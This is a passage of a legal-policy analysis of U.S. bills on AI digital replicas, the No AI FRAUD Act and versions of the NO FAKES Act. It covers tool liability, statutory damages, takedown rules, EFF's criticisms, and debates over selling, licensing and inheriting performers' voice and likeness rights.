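The later versions of the NO FAKES Act defined the tools they covered more carefully. PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*, a summary of that year's House version, describes protection for general-purpose products. Sellers faced liability only if a product was mainly designed to make unauthorized replicas, had little other use or was marketed for that purpose. U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same three tests and requires the replicas to be of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". It also protects the makers of other tools from liability for replicas their users publish.

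An iPhone clearly falls outside this definition. The company that preserves patients' voices is also much safer from liability, because its product has a substantial lawful use and a toolmaker is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that its product is prohibited. It remains uncertain whether the definition covers software that clones any uploaded voice, because the new wording still does not specify who has to identify the person.

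Under the 2026 bill, an individual owes $5,000 for each work that contains an unauthorized replica, and a company that is not an online service owes $25,000 per work. An online service also owes $25,000 per work if it has made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. If it has not, it owes $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. Legisletter's *S. 1367*, a summary of the 2025 Senate bill, lists the same $750,000 ceiling. A plaintiff who proves larger losses can collect those instead.

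The platform with 200 clips would owe $5 million if it made a good-faith effort but still failed to remove them, and as much as $150 million if it made no such effort. The $5 million is five times what it would have owed under H.R. 6943 if each clip counted as one violation, but the $150 million is far below $1 billion. A company other than an online service would owe $25,000 for each prohibited product it sells. The seller of the app with 20 singers would owe that amount, or $500,000 if each singer could collect separately, regardless of how many people downloaded the app.

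### Takedowns and repeat uploads

A platform can avoid these damages by complying with the takedown procedure. After receiving a valid notice, it must remove the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites built around user uploads must also remove later copies that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", an identifier for one specific file or recording. This addresses Wilson's complaint about reappearing advertisements, at least when someone uploads the same one again, but an altered version may not match.

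EFF considered the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act worse than the first, which had focused on replicas. It was not comparing the bill with H.R. 6943, whose tool provision was broader. EFF objected that the new version also targeted tools, required platforms to keep material from returning, and made it easier to unmask anonymous users. It acknowledged the limits on which tools were covered, but called them "cold comfort" because an accusation alone could get a tool removed. The 2026 text supports that concern. A notice can identify a product as well as a replica, so an app store that wants to keep its protection has to remove the product before any court has decided whether it is illegal.

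EFF's warning about filters is partly right. To find matching uploads, a platform must check new material against a list, even though the bill otherwise imposes no duty to monitor. But in June 2026 EFF wrote that platforms would have to look for "anything that might be a digital replica", which the text does not require. The *NO FAKES Act of 2025* already defined a fingerprint as an identifier that makes mistaken matches effectively impossible, and the 2026 bill keeps that definition. Platforms might still choose broader filters, as EFF says many do for copyright, because the bill does not penalize them for removing too much.

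The 2026 bill penalizes false notices at $25,000 or actual losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. Someone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether the video is satire counts as having lied. EFF doubts that this would deter a malicious complainant, and the victim of a false notice would still have to sue to collect.

The comedian could also send the platform a counter-notice, but it would require a street address, a statement under penalty of perjury and a signature witnessed in person by a notary. The platform could still decline to restore the video, and would otherwise have to wait at least 14 days, which would be too late for a video about a vote that week. An anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity to send a counter-notice, and might lose it anyway, because a complainant can get a subpoena for the user's identity from a court clerk without a judge's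 review.

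## Who would control a performer's voice and likeness

Under H.R. 6943, the person being copied might not have held the right to object. The bill made a person's rights in their voice and likeness "freely transferable and descendible, in whole or in part", so a singer could have sold them to a record label, and heirs could have inherited them. Rothman believed existing law already covered most of the abuses the sponsors cited, but she objected mainly to free transfer. She warned that it would let companies own the voices of the performers Congress was trying to protect.

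The seven organizations that wrote to the subcommittee the day before the hearing raised the same problem, warning that both bills increased the risk of performers and their heirs losing control over their performing rights. Their letter also appeared as the R Street Institute's *Coalition writes Congress on AI and free expression bills*.

### What the lawyer requirement covered

The bill before the U.S. Congress set conditions on any agreement that let someone use a replica of a performer "for a new performance" in an advertisement or expressive work. The performer had to have a lawyer, the agreement had to be in writing, and a court had to approve it if the performer was under 18. These conditions did not apply if a union's collective bargaining agreement governed the terms.

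Rothman called these protections "woefully inadequate". She described them as requiring that a performer either have a lawyer or be over 18, but the text required a lawyer whatever the performer's age. Her objection applies to the stricter version too, because young performers can seldom afford a good lawyer, and even a good one can't give them bargaining power they lack. The bill also did not require the lawyer to be independent of the company on the other side.

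She read the union exception as letting unions authorize outsiders to own all their members' voices. That goes beyond the text, which merely exempted an agreement from the other conditions when a union contract governed its terms. But the exception would have let a 16-year-old working under a union contract sign such an agreement without a lawyer or a judge's approval, and the bill set no minimum terms for the union contract.

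The conditions may not have applied to outright sales, because they covered agreements to use a replica in a new performance. A contract that transfers every right in a singer's voice changes who can authorize performances, but it need not authorize any particular one. On that reading, a 15-year-old could have sold the rights to her voice for life with no lawyer or judge involved, though state contract law might have let her cancel the sale. She might not even have needed a written contract, as she would to transfer a copyright. A court could instead have decided that a sale allowing the buyer to make new songs does authorize new performances, because otherwise any label could avoid the conditions by calling its contract a transfer. This second reading better fits the conditions' apparent purpose, although their wording favors the first.

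Whether the bill's conditions covered transfers of rights matters most to people who aren't performers. Rothman warned that these people could sign over their rights by accepting a website's terms of service, and Johnson compared such clauses to the arbitration clauses that companies bury in consumer contracts. Clicking "I agree" might have been enough to transfer the rights if the conditions didn't cover transfers, but not if they did, since almost nobody hires a lawyer to open an account.

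### Could a label have sued Taylor Swift for singing?

Rothman asked the subcommittee to imagine that Taylor Swift's first label had obtained permanent rights to her voice and likeness when she was young. The label could then release new songs in Swift's voice that she never wrote, put AI versions of her in videos and send holograms of her on tour. Rothman said it could even sue Swift for recording and performing new songs herself. In her written statement, Rothman named the label, Big Machine, but did not suggest that it had ever held such rights.

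The No AI FRAUD Act would have allowed the record label Big Machine to buy the rights to Taylor Swift's voice and likeness. The bill set no time limit on a transfer, so the label could have held those rights for the rest of Swift's life and for some years afterward. Swift was a teenager when she signed with Big Machine, so the label would have needed a court's approval if the bill's conditions for agreements with minors also covered transfers.

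The new songs would probably have been lawful under the bill too. It prohibited a replica only if the rights holder had not consented, and the label would have been the rights holder. If the label falsely implied that Swift endorsed the songs, she could still have sued under other laws, which the bill left in place. But a label that bought her federal right would probably have asked her to give up those claims in the same contract.

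Rothman's last claim, that the label could sue Swift for singing, is mostly wrong. A new song that Swift really sang would not be a digital voice replica, so the label could not have sued over her voice. It might have been able to sue over her likeness, because the bill made no such exception for digital depictions. On the broad reading that EFF feared, a music video or album cover would be a depiction of Swift, and the label could have sued her for publishing it without permission.

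Even then, Swift could have argued that a record label could not give the required consent, because the bill required it from "the individual holding" the rights and defined an individual as a human being. A court might have rejected that argument, since another clause expressly let companies sue over rights they had acquired.

The label's case would have been much stronger if Swift had used AI herself. At the hearing, Issa asked Wilson about singers who lose their voices and want to use AI to keep recording. His question was about copyright, but under H.R. 6943 such a recording would have been a digital voice replica, because the singer did not actually perform it. If she had sold the rights to her voice at 19, she would have needed the buyer's permission to recreate it at 60.

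### Labels that had bought nothing

The bill let any company sue without buying a musician's voice and likeness rights if it had an exclusive recording contract with a professional musician or an exclusive license to distribute the musician's recordings. It gave film studios no equivalent power. Rothman cited this clause as evidence that the bill mainly served the record industry.

The clause would have let a label sue only if the musician "has not authorized the use at issue". But the label would not have needed the musician's agreement to sue, even if the musician preferred to leave the matter alone. If a musician enjoyed a fan's AI duet and said nothing, the label could still have demanded at least $5,000 from the fan. The bill had no rule for dividing the money.

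One practical reason to let labels sue is that they have staff and lawyers that most musicians lack. Rothman accepted a narrower version of this idea, telling Johnson that Congress could let a label enforce its rights in a specific AI-generated recording while the artist was under contract. She also said that holders of exclusive licenses often have this power in other areas of intellectual property.

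### Transfers, licenses and deception

Rep. Ted Lieu asked whether Rothman's ban on transfers would stop an artist from selling a song for use in a future movie. She said it would not, because that is a license, in which the artist approves a specific use and keeps the right. The studio could still take action against anyone who used the recording without permission. But after a transfer, the buyer can approve uses the artist has never heard of.

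An exclusive license for all uses, worldwide and forever, can have the same effect as a sale because it leaves the artist almost nothing to control. Rothman therefore wanted each license to cover only a specific use or set of performances, and the person to keep control over what their computer-generated self says and does. H.R. 6943 had no such limit, and it let exclusive licensees sue just as buyers could.

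Rothman also argued that free transfer would increase the deception that Congress wanted to reduce. People who hear a new song in Swift's voice tend to assume that she sang it or at least approved it. If a label owned her voice, the song could be lawful under the bill even if she had done neither, and the label would not have to disclose that AI made it. Rothman said the bill would substantially cause the harm it was supposed to remedy.

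The amount of deception would depend on how many performers sold their rights and how well other consumer-protection laws restrained the buyers. Congress could also require disclosure without banning sales. Rothman told Kiley that Swift could send holograms on tour as long as she disclosed it. But a label on an AI song would inform the audience without giving the singer any say over the words.

### Public Knowledge's case for automatic return

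In a January 2024 article on both bills, Public Knowledge, a consumer-advocacy group, predicted that every record contract would gain a line requiring the artist to sign over their likeness to the label for any commercial use, for as long as the right lasted. The group reasoned that intellectual property licenses by default have no time limit and cover all purposes.

Testimony at the hearing supports the prediction. Issa asked Wilson whether the people who first signed her would have asked her to sign away many things, including rights of this kind, and she answered, "Oh, for sure." Rothman added that the NCAA, which governs college sports, had tried to include such terms for student athletes. Rothman (2024) later wrote in *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights* that Wilson said she would have lacked the bargaining power to keep her rights, which goes a little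 further than the transcript.

Public Knowledge wanted the rights to return to the artist automatically, after a period such as ten years or after the company had not used them for three years. It opposed schemes that make artists file paperwork to recover their rights, because large companies easily abuse them. In written questions to Rothman, Issa raised the possibility of letting people revoke an assignment later and asked how to reconcile this with freedom of contract. Automatic return would help an artist who has no lawyer or has forgotten what she signed more than a right to revoke would. Either approach would probably lower the price labels paid, since they would be buying a shorter or less secure right.

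Public Knowledge's broader complaint was that Congress did not need to create a property right. Most people do not earn money from their faces and worry more about fake pornography or someone impersonating them to an employer. The group instead suggested a privacy right or a law aimed directly at those harms.

The hearing record also contains Public Knowledge's *Letter to Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet*. In April 2024, Public Knowledge criticized the NO FAKES Act, particularly its 70 years of protection after death, which H.R. 6943 did not have. It said lawmakers were putting the entertainment industry ahead of the vast majority of Americans, who never license their voice or likeness.

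### The freedom to sell

Gaetz bluntly defended free transfer, asking why he should not be able to sell his voice to a robot, let it say anything, and spend the money on a sailboat. He argued that owning something means having exclusive use of it and the right to sell it. Mason agreed that Gaetz should have that right.

Rothman told Moran that she could accept calling the right a form of property, but that property need not be transferable. The law already stops people from selling their votes and organs. Gaetz's example also left out the effect on the audience. If a robot bought a congressman's voice, voters could hear what sounded like him endorsing a candidate he opposed, and the bill would give him no right to stop it.

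His example is still hard to answer on the seller's side, because the seller is an adult who understands the deal and wants the money. Rothman would have banned that sale too. She compared it to selling oneself into slavery and cited a 2006 ruling in which a California trial court refused to transfer O.J. Simpson's right of publicity to a creditor, likening the transfer to involuntary servitude. But Simpson, unlike a singer who signs a contract, had not agreed to give up the right. The buyer of a voice also cannot force the seller to work. Kiley, who thought he agreed with Rothman on transferability, suggested that such sales blur the line between a person and a product, an objection that applies even to willing sellers.

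The Simpson case suggests a risk that Gaetz did not mention, which is that creditors can often try to take property that its owner can freely sell. Rothman told Issa that Illinois prevents creditors from gaining control of a person's identity in bankruptcy. H.R. 6943 contained no such protection.

Rothman urged Congress not to create a transferable federal right. Issa told her he "couldn't agree with you more" and insisted that no contract should prevent a living artist from future work. Johnson worried about young artists who sign their first deal without good legal advice. Mason replied to Issa by pointing to the bill's lawyer requirement, which may not have covered transfers. He also said families should be free to make different business arrangements, but thought the subject needed much more discussion.

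Moran, one of the bill's original sponsors, also defended the freedom to contract, but he offered to work with Rothman on wording that would protect a person's identity. He wanted people to be able to make money now and their families to make money later. Neither goal requires letting people sell the right during their lifetime, since a license can bring in money now and heirs can inherit a right that its owner could not sell. Rothman left the hearing optimistic that the members would revise the bill, but it died in committee without amendment.

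### How long the rights lasted after death

H.R. 6943 would give heirs and buyers the rights to a performer's voice and likeness for "a period of ten years after the death of the individual". The rights would then end on proof that nobody had used the voice or likeness commercially for two years after that period, or when all the heirs and buyers had died. Rothman found it unclear whether the rights could otherwise last forever, and Public Knowledge thought the term might be longer or shorter than ten years.

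The clause ending the rights after two years of disuse makes little sense if they always expired after ten years, because there would be no rights left to end. The better reading is that commercial use could extend the rights indefinitely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) describes a similar rule in Tennessee, where the right lasts as long as someone continuously exploits it. The rights could also have ended before ten years if every heir died within that time, but selling them to a company, which does not die, would have removed that limit.

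Johnny Cash's estate supported the bill, but whether it could have benefited depended on how the ten-year term was read. Issa opened the hearing with a video of an AI Cash performing a song the singer never recorded, and said the estate should be properly compensated. Cash died in 2003, so a strict ten-year limit would have expired in 2013 and the estate would have gained nothing. If commercial use extended the term, the estate might still have had a claim, because the bill also covered people who died before it took effect.

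Rothman objected that this rule rewarded families for commercializing the dead. A family that wanted to keep a singer's image out of advertisements would eventually lose the power to stop others from using it. Estate taxes could add to the pressure to commercialize, because heirs might owe tax on the value of a right they never wanted to exploit. Issa raised a different problem with inheritance. When Priscilla Presley helped produce a film about her life with Elvis, his estate refused to allow his music in it, and Issa wondered whether Elvis himself would have said no.

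The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that protection after death was unnecessary to safeguard working artists, living people's dignity and the public. If Congress wanted it anyway, the Office recommended an initial term of less than 20 years, with a possible extension for continued commercial use. H.R. 6943 came close to that recommendation, though its extension had no clear end.

### Limits on licenses in the NO FAKES Act

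H.R. 6943 would have let people sell their digital replica rights outright. The Copyright Office recommended letting people only license those rights, with safeguards and extra protection for minors.

The NO FAKES Act also moved toward limiting transfers. Rothman had criticized its October 2023 draft for allowing them, and EFF called the transferable right the draft's most dangerous aspect. The April 2025 version banned assignment during a person's lifetime and limited licenses to ten years. It also required licenses to include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and required court approval for licenses involving minors.

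These changes would have ruled out the purchase in the Swift example, but Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, argued that performers could still lose control. The license was limited to ten years, but the company could keep using replicas it had made during that time. A label could therefore record several hundred songs in a singer's cloned voice in the ninth year and go on selling them after the license ended.

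Rothman also doubted that the required description would protect performers much. If a court accepted "in audio-visual works" as specific enough, a performer could unknowingly license her replica for pornography. An "authorized representative" could also sign a license without the person's knowledge, so a young athlete could be bound by a license that a manager signed, or an adult by one that a parent signed years earlier.

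The 2025 bill protected performers less than H.R. 6943 in one respect, because it did not require the person granting a license to have a lawyer. Rothman, who had called the earlier requirement inadequate, asked Congress to add a lawyer requirement to the new bill. Her positions are consistent, since a lawyer is more useful to someone negotiating a limited license than to someone selling a voice forever. In The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision*, she added that if a license could not describe each use in detail, the person granting it should get to review and approve the uses later.

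In May 2026, the sponsors added a takedown procedure and a library exemption. These changes would not stop a manager from licensing a singer's voice without telling her, or a label from selling its stockpile of cloned songs after the license expired.
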